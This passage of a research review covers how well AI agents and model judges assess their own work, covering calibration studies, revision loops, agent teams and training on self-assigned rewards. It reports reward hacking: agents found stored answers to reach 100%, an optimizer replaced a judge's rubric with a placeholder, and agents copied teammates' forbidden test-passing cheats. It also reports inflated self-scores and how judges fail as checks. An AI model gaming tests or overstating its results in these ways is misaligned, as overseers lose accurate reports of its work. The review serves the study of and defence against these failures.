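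Bug-finding reviews took about 23 steps and cost 52 cents each, compared with 13 steps and 23 cents for standard reviews. The bug-finding reviews lowered the average estimate for all three models and reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. At the 70% threshold, they would have let through 45% of failing patches instead of 72%.

A lower average could mean that the reviewer found more bugs, but the prompt may also have lowered its estimates for all patches, good or bad. To check, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell for working and failing patches.

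| Model | Fall for working patches | Fall for failing patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

GPT lowered its estimates almost equally for passing and failing patches, so the prompt didn't help it tell which patches worked. Gemini and Claude lowered theirs more for failing patches, and their AUROC improved. The prompt may help some models find faults, but with only 100 tasks, chance could also account for these differences (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude).

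The bug-finding prompt also made the models disagree more. If any estimate above 50% counts as a prediction of success, all three models made the same prediction on 87% of tasks when asked before starting them, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With the bug-finding prompt, the models agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. Agreement among the models was a poor reason to trust a prediction under either prompt.

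### Recalibrating the estimates

If a prompt only shifts every estimate down, a builder can get the same benefit more cheaply by adjusting the numbers. The rescaling that cut the ECE of GPT's standard reviews to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt, was Platt scaling. It replaces an estimate s with

1/(1 + e^−(as + b)).

The method chooses a and b so that the adjusted estimates fit the outcomes of tasks whose results are known.

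Rescaling can't improve a ranking, though, and GPT's ranking was close to chance. When estimates carry no information about success, the best value of a is zero, so every patch's adjusted score is the overall success rate. A builder could use that score to forecast that about 35 of the next 100 patches will work, but not to choose which ones to send back.

The forecast also depends on new tasks being about as hard as the old ones. A curve fitted when the agent solved 35% of its tasks would give estimates that are far too low if the agent began to solve 70%. Even without such a change, a success rate measured on 100 tasks has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so an ECE of 0.01 is unlikely to hold on new tasks.

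### Possible causes of the gap

Self-preference doesn't explain the overconfidence. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini review 25 patches from each other as well as 25 of their own, with these average estimates:

| Reviewer | GPT's patches | Gemini's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 72% |

GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than it rated Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, by 19 points, and GPT's patches did pass more often on the full set of tasks. Subtracting each reviewer's average and each author's average, as Teja and colleagues did with image questions, leaves only about 1 point of self-preference. Gemini's ratings were also about 19 points higher than GPT's for both authors' patches. The sample is small and doesn't include Claude, but the reviewers were overconfident about each other's patches too, so self-preference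 can't be the main cause of the overconfidence.

Comparing estimates with test results measures the gap but doesn't explain it. The reviewers may have missed bugs they could have found by running the code. They may have learned in training to state high probabilities. Some tests may also have been wrong or required behaviour the task description didn't mention.

Faulty tests affect such measurements. Rabanser and colleagues compared results on all 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, with results on the 26 tasks that had no known errors. Calibration was noticeably better on the smaller set, because an agent that solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Bad tests are unlikely to explain most of the gap on SWE-bench Pro, though. For Gemini's average estimate of 77% to be right, the tests would have had to wrongly reject 55 of every 100 patches.

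### Data analysis without an answer key

Many tasks have no tests, and the results for code may not carry over to them. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, instead checked whether an agent could predict how stable a conclusion was. They had GPT-5.2-Codex analyse 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, and answer on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). They ran 100 analyses of each dataset with small changes that shouldn't affect a competent analyst, such as irrelevant extra columns or a leading remark from the user. They then ran 100 more after shuffling every column separately, which destroyed any real relationships between the columns.

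A supervising agent reviewed the code and conclusion of each run and estimated how many of 100 repeats, with slightly different but reasonable choices, would give a more positive answer. The researchers compared this estimate with the share of the other runs that did give one. The rank correlation between the two was 0.34 on the original data and 0.18 on the shuffled data, where a warning would have been most useful. On the shuffled data, the analysing agent sometimes still reported a strong relationship, either because it misinterpreted statistical significance or because it tried several tests and relied on the most favourable one.

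Most of the supervisor's estimates were between 30 and 70, so it didn't show the extreme confidence of the code reviewers. But it had little opportunity to, because the question asked where one run ranked among similar runs, and such ranks average around 50 however good or bad the analyses are. The experiment therefore shows that the supervisor mostly couldn't identify unusual conclusions. It doesn't test whether the conclusions were correct, since an agent can reach the same wrong answer every time.

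A single analysis could easily mislead a user who relied on this kind of review. For each of the 11 datasets, at least one run supported a "yes", but six datasets failed at least one of the researchers' checks. These checks tested whether the agent said "yes" consistently and whether its answers differed from its answers on shuffled data.

### Shopping, household and web tasks

Agents that use tools can be badly calibrated and still rank their own runs well. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) tested five models on simulated online shopping (WebShop), household chores in a text simulation (ALFWorld) and tasks on copies of real websites (REAL). It also tested them on versions of WebShop and ALFWorld in which half of the instructions lacked important details. The agents stated their confidence at every step, under three prompting methods.

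GPT-5.1 was overconfident at the final step on all five benchmarks with every method, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.24 and 0.66. This may be partly because the agents rated their confidence that an action would move the task forward, and a sensible action can still be part of a run that fails.

The same confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.90 on WebShop and 0.85 to 0.95 on ALFWorld, much higher than for the code reviewers. On REAL, it ranged from 0.42 to 0.73. Matsnev concludes that such scores can help rank runs but need recalibration before anyone reads them as probabilities. After recalibration, these scores would still be useful on WebShop and ALFWorld, unlike GPT's code reviews.

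The agents may have ranked their runs well because failure was easier to see. A shopping agent can notice that the store has no matching product, while a patch can look fine but fail a test that the reviewer never sees. On ALFWorld, the number of steps alone also predicted failure very well, since failed runs were usually longer. Matsnev scored each run as 1 divided by its number of steps, without using confidence, and got an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.99.

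Asking agents for their confidence also slightly lowered their success rate. Average success across all models and benchmarks was 28.6% with the simplest method and 27.0% with the one that asked for the most information about uncertainty. In some of the runs that failed only under the longer prompt, the agent spent much of its reasoning on whether the request was clear and little on what to do next.

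### When agents were better calibrated

Some agents look well calibrated mainly because their tasks are easy for them. The table shows Matsnev's results for DeepSeek-v3.2-exp with one of the methods, using the average confidence over each run.

| Benchmark | Tasks solved | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 70.8% | 0.09 |
| WebShop | 8.1% | 0.60 |
| REAL | 2.0% | 0.80 |

The agent was confident on all three benchmarks, but it succeeded often enough to justify its confidence only on ALFWorld. Even there, its AUROC was just 0.67.

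Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and asked each agent to rate its confidence when it finished a task. Recent models, especially Anthropic's, were noticeably better calibrated than older ones. On τ-bench, they also got better at giving successful attempts higher confidence than failed ones. But on GAIA, a set of research and reasoning tasks that require tools, this ability didn't noticeably improve, and it became worse in some of the newest models. The researchers think developers may have trained models specifically for calibration. Higher success rates could also explain part of the improvement, because they bring results closer to estimates that were already high.

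However, higher success can't be the whole explanation. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 predicted its own scores more accurately than the largest Qwen3.5 model, even though Sonnet performed worse on average. Their agents had to find and run specialist scientific models, for example to estimate the redshift of galaxies from images. The agents overestimated their scores on average, and the smallest Qwen model did so the most.

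Agents predicted their own scores more accurately when they had more information about the task. Wiedmann and colleagues varied the instructions from a bare description to a full recipe. The full recipe sharply reduced the error in predicted scores, and it also improved the work and lowered the cost. An agent that knows which steps a task requires may find it easier to judge whether it has completed them, though the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of doing better work.

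Telling the agents to check their answers had very little effect. In tests with two mid-sized models, 19% of runs checked an answer against reference data without such an instruction, and 22% did with the strictest prompt, which told the agents to report their evidence and not to submit until it was convincing. About three-quarters of runs checked only that the answer had the right format.

The researchers then gave the agents a tool that scored their current answer against the correct solution. The share of runs with a real check roughly tripled under every prompt. The error in predicted scores fell sharply, as expected, since the tool gave the agents their actual scores. The more useful finding is that agents used a proper check when they had one, largely regardless of the prompt. Agents in a pipeline would usually have only a weaker check, such as a set of examples with known answers,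 and Wiedmann and colleagues didn't measure how much of the benefit would remain.

Feedback about earlier results helps less than a check on the current work. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming jobs in a row, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure. They chose the jobs so that a model could solve about half, and told it the result of each job it accepted. Every model's average estimate of its chance of success stayed above 50%, even after repeated failures. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 still earned more, mostly because they turned down more jobs. Their ability to tell which jobs they could do improved only slightly.

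Training on outcomes can improve calibration more. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026), it reduced a small household-task agent's expected calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12. A builder with access to a model's internal activity may not need to ask for its confidence. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) used the internal activity of three small open models to predict whether they would complete programming and database tasks. The predictions were consistently better than those based only on the models' outputs.

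## Revision loops and agent teams: scores that rise without better work

Reward hacking means raising a measured score without improving the quality behind it. Researchers know it best from training, but it can also happen in a revision loop, where the model's weights don't change. Suppose the market-summary writer submits a draft that deserves a 6, and the reviewer asks for more sources. The writer adds eight links, some of them to pages that don't support the figures beside them. The reviewer counts the links without opening them and raises its score to 8, but a human editor who opens them still gives the draft a 6.

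Choosing the highest-scored of several drafts also exploits the reviewer's errors, but only those that the drafts happen to trigger. Revision can exploit more of them, because each round of comments gives the writer more information about what the reviewer rewards. If both agents run the same model, they probably misjudge quality in some of the same ways, so the writer is less likely to detect a comment that would make the draft worse.

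The damage is usually limited to the draft, unless the pipeline saves the loop's output. Wahi notes that a misleading explanation from one loop may affect one answer, while a misleading line in shared instructions can affect a whole class of later answers.

### Essays revised for five rounds

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) were the first to clearly demonstrate this with human raters. They started with 23 college application essays written by people. One model acted as both judge and author. In each round, it commented on the essay as the judge and scored it from 1 to 10 overall and on grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style, then rewrote it as the author. After five rounds, each essay had six versions, including the original. Three human raters scored each version with the same rubric, and no rater saw two versions of the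 same essay.

When GPT-3.5 both rewrote and judged the essays, it gave the originals scores similar to those from human raters. It then scored the rewritten essays much higher than the raters did, and the human scores fell in the last round.

Pan and colleagues tested whether the gap between the judge's scores and human scores came from the revision loop or whether the model rates polished essays higher than people do. They used a second judge with the same model and instructions, which was given one essay at a time and none of the earlier conversation. Its scores stayed close to the human ones. Since both judges scored the same essays, the first judge's inflation must have come largely from the history of drafts and comments.

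The researchers also let the author and the judge each see either one or three earlier rounds. The judge's scores clearly diverged from the human ones when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and more so with three rounds than with one. When one role saw more rounds than the other, the gap was not statistically significant. The amount of history can't explain this, because a pair that saw one and three rounds had more history than a pair that saw one each. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. But each setting had only 23 essays, and a significant gap in one setting and a non-significant gap in another don't prove that the two settings differ.

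A judge that hadn't seen the history did much better on essays here than fresh reviewers did on software patches in Kaddour and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because most of an essay's faults are visible in the text.

GPT-4 showed a weaker effect. Its scores as a judge were still higher than the human ones, but the human scores also rose in the later rounds. GPT-4 may have been a fairer judge, or it may have been a better editor whose essays improved enough to partly justify its scores. This doesn't establish that the effect is weaker in current models, because Pan and colleagues compared only two older OpenAI models over five rounds. Comparisons of models judging their own and others' work also found no consistent decline in self-preference as models improved.

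### Ten rounds of self-refinement

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran longer loops with six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini. The models translated sentences, wrote texts containing a list of required words, or solved mathematics problems. They then criticised and revised their own output for up to ten rounds. Inflation, which Xu and colleagues call self-bias, grew during the loop on all three tasks.

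For most translations, the true score came from an automatic comparison with a reference translation. As a check, a graduate student scored samples of the first and last translations from Yoruba to English, on a scale from −25 to 0. GPT-4 scored its own work 8.1 points too high at the start and 14.6 points too high after ten rounds. Gemini's overestimate grew from 9.6 to 17.6 points. The student's scores showed no measurable improvement.

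In one example, the original sentence described four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic but no longer were. GPT-4's translation described four non-diabetic rats that had developed diabetes. Its first revision changed "At this point" to "Currently", and its second changed that to "Presently", but both kept the wrong meaning. The human scores for the three versions were −11, −12 and −11, while GPT-4's were −11, −10 and 0, a perfect score.

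These loops kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version, so some of the inflation may come from keeping revisions that scored high by chance. Pan and colleagues always kept the new version, so this selection effect can't explain their result.

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, revision raised the share of GPT-3.5's texts that contained every required word from about 2% to about 20% by the fifth round. The real gains then levelled off, while self-bias continued to grow. Larger models had less self-bias, and accurate feedback from outside the model reduced it and improved quality.

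### Loops with newer models

Newer models can also fail to improve their work, though not always because the writer follows a mistaken reviewer. Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite convert pictures of tables into HTML. In each of seven rounds, the same model scored its latest version from 0 to 100, listed the errors and revised it. Afterwards, a fixed formula scored all eight versions from 0 to 1 against the correct table.

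On 476 financial tables, average accuracy fell from 0.792 to 0.772. The final version was worse than the first for 42% of the tables and better for 24%. On 272 tables from other documents, the average barely changed. The loop did produce some better versions, and always choosing the most accurate of the eight would have raised accuracy on the financial tables by 0.019. Choosing the version the model scored highest, with ties broken at random, lowered accuracy by 0.014, about as much as choosing a version at random did. In nearly half of all pairs of differing versions, the model gave both versions the same score.

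Kim then removed the judge's feedback and just told the model to improve its previous version. On the 99 tables that both runs completed, accuracy fell by the same amount, so the feedback wasn't causing the decline. The model sometimes rebuilt parts that were already right. For example, it turned a section label in an ordinary cell into a heading across the whole table. In a later comparison without feedback, an instruction to preserve the structure cut the number of badly damaged financial tables from 17 to 4, but didn't raise average accuracy.

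A loop can therefore lower quality without reward hacking, because the writer keeps changing good work and the reviewer doesn't detect the damage. The size of the effect is uncertain. The average decline was smaller or absent in Kim's later runs, and some of the damage was to the dataset's formatting conventions, which a human reader might not mind. In a smaller test with other models as writers, the loop helped one model whose first versions were poor.

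A rising score can also be partly due to chance. Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, used Qwen3.6-35B to review and edit 984 research papers for ten rounds. In one setting, the model could make only cosmetic edits. In another, the prompt neither forbade nor encouraged deeper changes. In a third, the model could even invent evidence. As a control, the researchers had the model score the unedited papers again.

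| Treatment of the paper | Score rose | Score unchanged | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits, scored again | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Cosmetic edits only | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| No explicit limit on edits | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Invented evidence allowed | 36% | 36% | 28% |

Cosmetic editing raised 36% of the scores, but 27% rose without any editing. Increases clearly outnumbered decreases only when the model had edited the papers, so the edits still had an effect. Letting the model invent evidence didn't improve scores more than cosmetic editing did. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that the new material may have contradicted the rest of the paper, or that the model's safeguards may have kept it from inventing much. No human rated the edited papers, so the experiment can't show how much of the increase was deserved.

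In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) had people check what such revisions fixed, although the reviewer and the writer in their simulation were different models. After one revision, GPT-5.5's average score for papers by human authors rose from 4.99 to 5.29 out of 10. For 22 papers, the researchers listed the complaints that the reviewer made about the original but not the revision. They left out complaints that rewriting alone couldn't resolve, such as requests for new comparisons. The revisions had addressed 81 of the remaining 174 complaints, so part of the gain was real. The other 93 problems were still there, but the reviewer no longer mentioned them. Some of these complaints may have disappeared by chance, since a model can raise different points each time it reviews a paper.

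### Rewriting instructions to raise a score

A loop can also revise an agent's instructions, so that whatever raised the score affects later work. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes running such loops in production for several months, for contract analysis, legal compliance and code quality. The earlier example of a prompt that adopted a judge's preferred vocabulary comes from that paper.

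The reported score on one suite of 47 contract cases was 100%, but the agents had found stored answers in their working environment. In a clean environment, the score was 68.1%, or 32 cases. The same problem affected six suites, all with reported scores of 100% and clean scores from 35.3% to 88.9%. A revision loop that keeps the highest-scoring version might preserve copied answers like these. The gaps don't measure a judge's leniency, since even a perfectly accurate judge would have passed the copied answers.

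Wahi also tuned a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. Human experts had scored 15 code directories, and a model calibrated to their scores had labelled another 39. On the 15 directories, which were used for tuning, the judge exactly matched the experts' scores 80% of the time. Across all 54, it matched the labels 51.9% of the time. If it again matched 12 of the first 15, it matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%. The judge's instructions had probably become too closely fitted to the 15 examples, but errors in the model's labels could account for part of the drop.

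Rewriting this judge's rubric four times did not improve its scoring. Asking it to give its reasons before the score then raised the number of exact matches from 23 to 28 out of 54, though each figure comes from a single run. In one serious error, the judge gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a service that never released the memory it used and would eventually crash. A human expert gave the service 1.

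In an early version of the system, the optimizer replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then lacked the ratings the scoring program expected, so the program recorded a 3 for everything. These 3s were slightly closer to the experts' scores than the judge's real ratings had been, with the average error falling from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop kept the broken instructions.

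### Checks that the judge can't override

Wahi's remedy is to keep model judges as advisers and give fixed rules the final say. It has five layers:

- Agents work in an environment without tools or results from earlier runs.
- Separate agents diagnose failures, propose a change to the instructions and grade the change. None of them can apply it, and each starts every iteration without memory of earlier ones.
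- A program rejects any change that makes too many edits, adds too many examples, tells the agent to use tools or breaks the output format. The grading agent can't overrule it.
- The loop sets some test cases aside at the start and never shows them to the agents that propose or grade changes.
- Each suite includes a case that no honest agent could pass, so a perfect score triggers an audit.

The last idea came from an accident. The contract suite included a faulty case whose expected answer was nonsensical, and the leak was discovered when the agents passed it.

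After each change, the system reruns the training cases and undoes the change if the pass rate falls. Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals in about 50 iterations. In six of them, the grading agent had approved a change that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The 13 include the placeholder incident, which Wahi says only a human audit caught, so the total slightly overstates what the checks achieved.

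The checks are better at catching leaked answers and broken formats than at catching leniency. For contract work in free text, a model judge decides whether each case passes. If new instructions exploit that judge's leniency, the pass rate rises and the system keeps the instructions. Testing on the cases set aside doesn't solve this, because a model judge grades those too. Wahi lists leniency as only partly addressed, and has no fixed check for a judge that treats a punctuation error as more serious than an illegal contract term. The agent that proposes changes can also see why earlier attempts failed and try up to three times, so it may learn to satisfy the grader instead of improving the instructions.

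### Cheating that spreads through a team

Agents in a team may copy work that a reviewer or an automatic test has accepted. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which covers 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer. The honest options were to fail that test or report it. Agents cheated if they wrote code specifically to pass it, which the instructions forbade.

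When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid then showed agents the same cheat with different labels, and in another experiment, an AI reviewer decided whether to accept it. The table combines results from three experiments, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

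| What the shared record showed | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| An accepted cheat | 96% |

The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, even though it ran the same model as the workers. Sharing a model therefore didn't make it lenient toward this fault, which may be easy to spot in the code. But rejecting a cheat didn't undo the effect of showing it to other agents. No correct solution could pass the faulty test, but agents could learn from the record how to pass it by cheating.

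Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and nothing in the network labelled any work as accepted. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. When they posted warnings, it ended at 12%.

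These rates depend heavily on the task and the model. On a second problem in the same networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites another experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

A wrong approval in a pipeline with one writer lets one bad draft through, but in a team with a shared record it can also lead other agents to repeat the fault, and it makes later correction harder. After an honest teammate's warning, 20% of agents still cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was already marked as accepted in the record. In most of these experiments the approvals came from an automatic test, so the results don't show how often a lenient model reviewer would spread a fault this way.

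Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Removing the labels alone helped little, as 74 of 84 agents still copied the cheat without them, compared with 81 with them. Vaid didn't test whether removing the cheat itself would work better.

Starting a new conversation reduced cheating. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated 70% of the time on the next if they continued in the same conversation, even though the next problem's record was empty. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated. In both comparisons, the rate was 32% if the first problem's record had been empty.

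### Signs that a loop has gone wrong

The clearest sign of score inflation is an internal score that rises while an outside score stays flat or falls. The outside score can come from hidden tests or from people who rate a sample of first and final drafts without knowing which is which. In Wahi's largest suite, both scores rose. The pass rate increased by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 cases available to the loop and by 10.5 points, or only two cases, on the 19 set aside.

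In *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026), judge models from other families also scored refined ideas higher. They rated 72 research ideas with the method that produced each one hidden. Refined ideas averaged 6.87 on a 9-point scale, and unrefined ones averaged 5.31. Favouritism by the original model is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the judges could still share a bias toward the same kind of writing.

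Longer output is a weaker sign. If a reviewer rewards length without checking correctness, the writer can raise its score by elaborating. But shorter work can also score higher. In the simulation by Li and colleagues, model-written papers were shorter than human-written ones and still received higher scores from the model reviewers. Anything that increases from round to round without a reason in the task, such as links, headings or stock phrases, is worth watching for.

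A third sign is that scores improve only on the criteria the reviewer named. *HLER* (2026) describes a pipeline for economic research in which the reviewer agent's average score rose from 4.8 to 6.3 out of 10 over successive drafts. Clarity rose by 2.1 points and novelty by only 0.3. The drafts may really have improved in this way, since rewriting can make a paper clearer but can't easily make its idea new. Or the reviewer may have been giving credit for changes it had requested. The reported scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

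In the essays revised by GPT-3.5, human and model scores both kept rising on only one criterion, grammar and punctuation. On depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after the first revision or later fell, so most of the later rounds added little that readers valued.

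## Training experiments: the model's own grade as its reward

Unlike a revision loop, training on self-assigned scores changes the model's weights. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a well-known version. The model writes several answers to each request and then scores them as a judge. Training on pairs of these answers makes the model more likely to write the higher-scored one and less likely to write the lower-scored one. The updated model then writes and scores new answers for the next round of training.

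The method is cheap because nobody has to be paid to label answers. It can work if the model usually ranks its better answers above its worse ones. But training also favours any answer that the judge overrates, so each round further trains the writer to produce such answers.

### What the reward adds to ordinary overconfidence

Africa and Ting, who proved that top grades are the best policy for a model that sets its own reward, also tested whether training leads models to that policy. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each run had 500 rounds and used one of three arrangements:

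- **Outside reward:** the model only answered, and the ground truth set the reward.
- **Grade ignored:** the model answered and graded itself from 0 to 1, but the ground truth still set the reward.
- **Grade as reward:** the model answered and graded itself, and its grade was the reward.

On summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and 0.55 when the grade did not affect training. On film reviews, it was about 0.20 in the first case and close to zero or negative in the second.

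The last two arrangements used the same prompts and differed only in whether the model's grade counted toward its reward. The extra 0.37 on summaries therefore comes from the reward, while the other 0.55 appeared without any incentive to inflate. Runs with an outside reward show how well a model learns the task without grading itself, but they can't separate these two effects because they produced no self-grades.

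The 0.55 probably overstates the models' overconfidence, because the ground truth for summaries was ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words gets a low score. This affects both arrangements, so the difference between them is more reliable than either figure.

Inflation can grow because grades rise or because the work gets worse. When Llama's grades for its own summaries were the reward, they approached 1, but its ROUGE score was only about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under the outside reward. Mistral also inflated its grades but still got 75% of the arithmetic right, so a model can learn part of a task while learning to overrate itself.

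Leaving the grade out of the reward removed the incentive to inflate it but didn't reward accurate grading. A grade of 1.0 earned the same reward as a grade of 0.3 if the answers were equally good, so training gave models no incentive to correct their initial overconfidence.

### Self-play against a judge without an answer key

In most pipelines, the writer can't set its own grade and can only try to write text that the reviewer will approve. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found large inflation in this case too. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of a set of grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K), then judged each one without seeing the correct answer. Training then favoured accepted answers over rejected ones. Zhou switched off the model's extended reasoning when it wrote answers, to keep its accuracy low enough that the judge would have plenty of wrong answers to accept.

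After training, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, but accuracy stayed at about 20%. These figures are averages over three runs, measured on 1,319 new problems.

Since one model played both roles, training might have made the judge more lenient. To check, Zhou had the original, untrained judge assess the answers on a smaller set of problems. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written afterwards, so the wrong answers had become more convincing. The wrong answers it accepted after training were also shorter on average, so padding does not explain the increase. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the judge's scores did not inflate and accuracy rose by 3 percentage points.

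The gap between approval and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers. The table compares this limit with the gaps Zhou observed, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics, reasoning off | 20.9% | 79.1 | 73.5 | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics, reasoning off | 32.0% | 68.0 | 62.0 | 93.0% |
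| Qwen3-4B, mathematics, reasoning on | 83.6% | 16.4 | 8.6 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 89.3% | 10.7 | −4.1 | not reported |

With reasoning on, the judge still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The gap was small mainly because the model made few mistakes, so a builder who tested this arrangement on easy problems could badly underestimate the gap on harder ones.

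Judges not used in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers. The share they accepted rose from 48% to 57% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 76% to 92% for Gemma 3 12B. When Qwen, Llama and Gemma all had to approve an answer, an average of 65% of the wrong ones still passed across three runs.

Using that unanimous verdict as the reward didn't solve the problem either. During training, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, a larger judge that Zhou had kept out of the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. The model had apparently learned to write answers that persuade many judges, as one would expect if the judges share errors.

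Inflation didn't occur every time. Zhou ran the experiment five times with Gemma 3 12B as both writer and judge, changing only the random seed. In three runs, the judge's approval rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy, while the other two showed no inflation. A single run without inflation is therefore weak evidence that a self-grading reward is safe. Inflation was weaker with Llama 3.1 8B, which at first accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, so starting with a strict judge may help.

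### Making the judge answer first

Zhou then changed how the judge reached its verdict. Telling it to recompute the answer and reject anything uncertain didn't help much: it still accepted 71.9% of the trained model's wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the submitted one, it accepted only 1.2%. Both figures come from 128 problems. Hiding the submitted answer until the judge had solved the problem worked equally well on the full test set, and the judge still accepted 97% of the correct answers.

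A judge that independently commits to its own answer can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its rate of wrong acceptances therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7%. The judge that accepted 71.9% of wrong answers must have been influenced by the answer in front of it, even though it was instructed to recompute.

Zhou also used the hidden-answer version as the training reward. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The new reward prevented inflated grades, but accuracy stayed flat.

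The conditions were unusually favourable because the judge could solve 93% of the problems, while the writer, with its reasoning restricted, got only about 20% right. In most pipelines, the writer and reviewer can reason to a similar extent, so the reviewer will often repeat the writer's mistakes. Zhou acknowledges that strongly correlated errors would weaken the protection.

A weak judge can do worse when it writes its own solution before grading. In a test without further training, judges chose among 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems. Writing a solution first cut the gap between approval and true success from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge. But the gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method is also hard to apply to a market summary, because two good summaries can differ.

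### Early gains and a late collapse

Self-grading can also improve a model substantially before it fails. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same kind of mathematics problems but let it write out solutions. After each solution, they asked the current version of the model, "Is the answer correct?" and used the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes" as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, almost exactly the same as in runs that used the correct answers as the reward.

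When Rentschler and Roberts continued training well beyond that point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer many times or including phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". They think the model was exploiting acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with whatever a question suggests.

They then averaged the verdicts of four evaluators: the model itself, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. This agrees with Zhou's finding that training can defeat several judges at once.

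Giving the evaluator a small amount of ground truth worked much better. Rentschler and Roberts showed it the correct answer to some training problems before asking for its verdict. Accuracy remained stable when they did this for 10% of problems and fell only slightly when they did it for 1%. They suggest that these problems anchor the evaluator's idea of correctness.

The form of the reward may also explain why so few problems with known answers were enough. If the evaluator doesn't have the answer, a more persuasive wrong solution might raise the probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99, which raises its logarithm by about 0.1. If the evaluator does have the answer, it might give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 for a correct solution and 0.001 for a wrong one, a difference of 6.9 in the logarithm. In this example, one problem with a known answer has as much influence as about 70 without one.

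Stopping training early also avoids the collapse, but the builder still needs some labelled problems to know when to stop, because the reward keeps rising even during the collapse.

Rewarding correct answers can also cause problems, and asking the evaluator a different question can sometimes help. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts gave the model the correct answer with each training problem, then tested it with random answers instead. Models rewarded for correct answers, whether by an answer key or by the evaluator, learned to justify whatever answer they saw. The researchers trained another model with rewards based on whether the evaluator judged that its reasoning logically supported its conclusion, even if the conclusion was wrong. That model ignored the false answers and solved over 80% of the problems.

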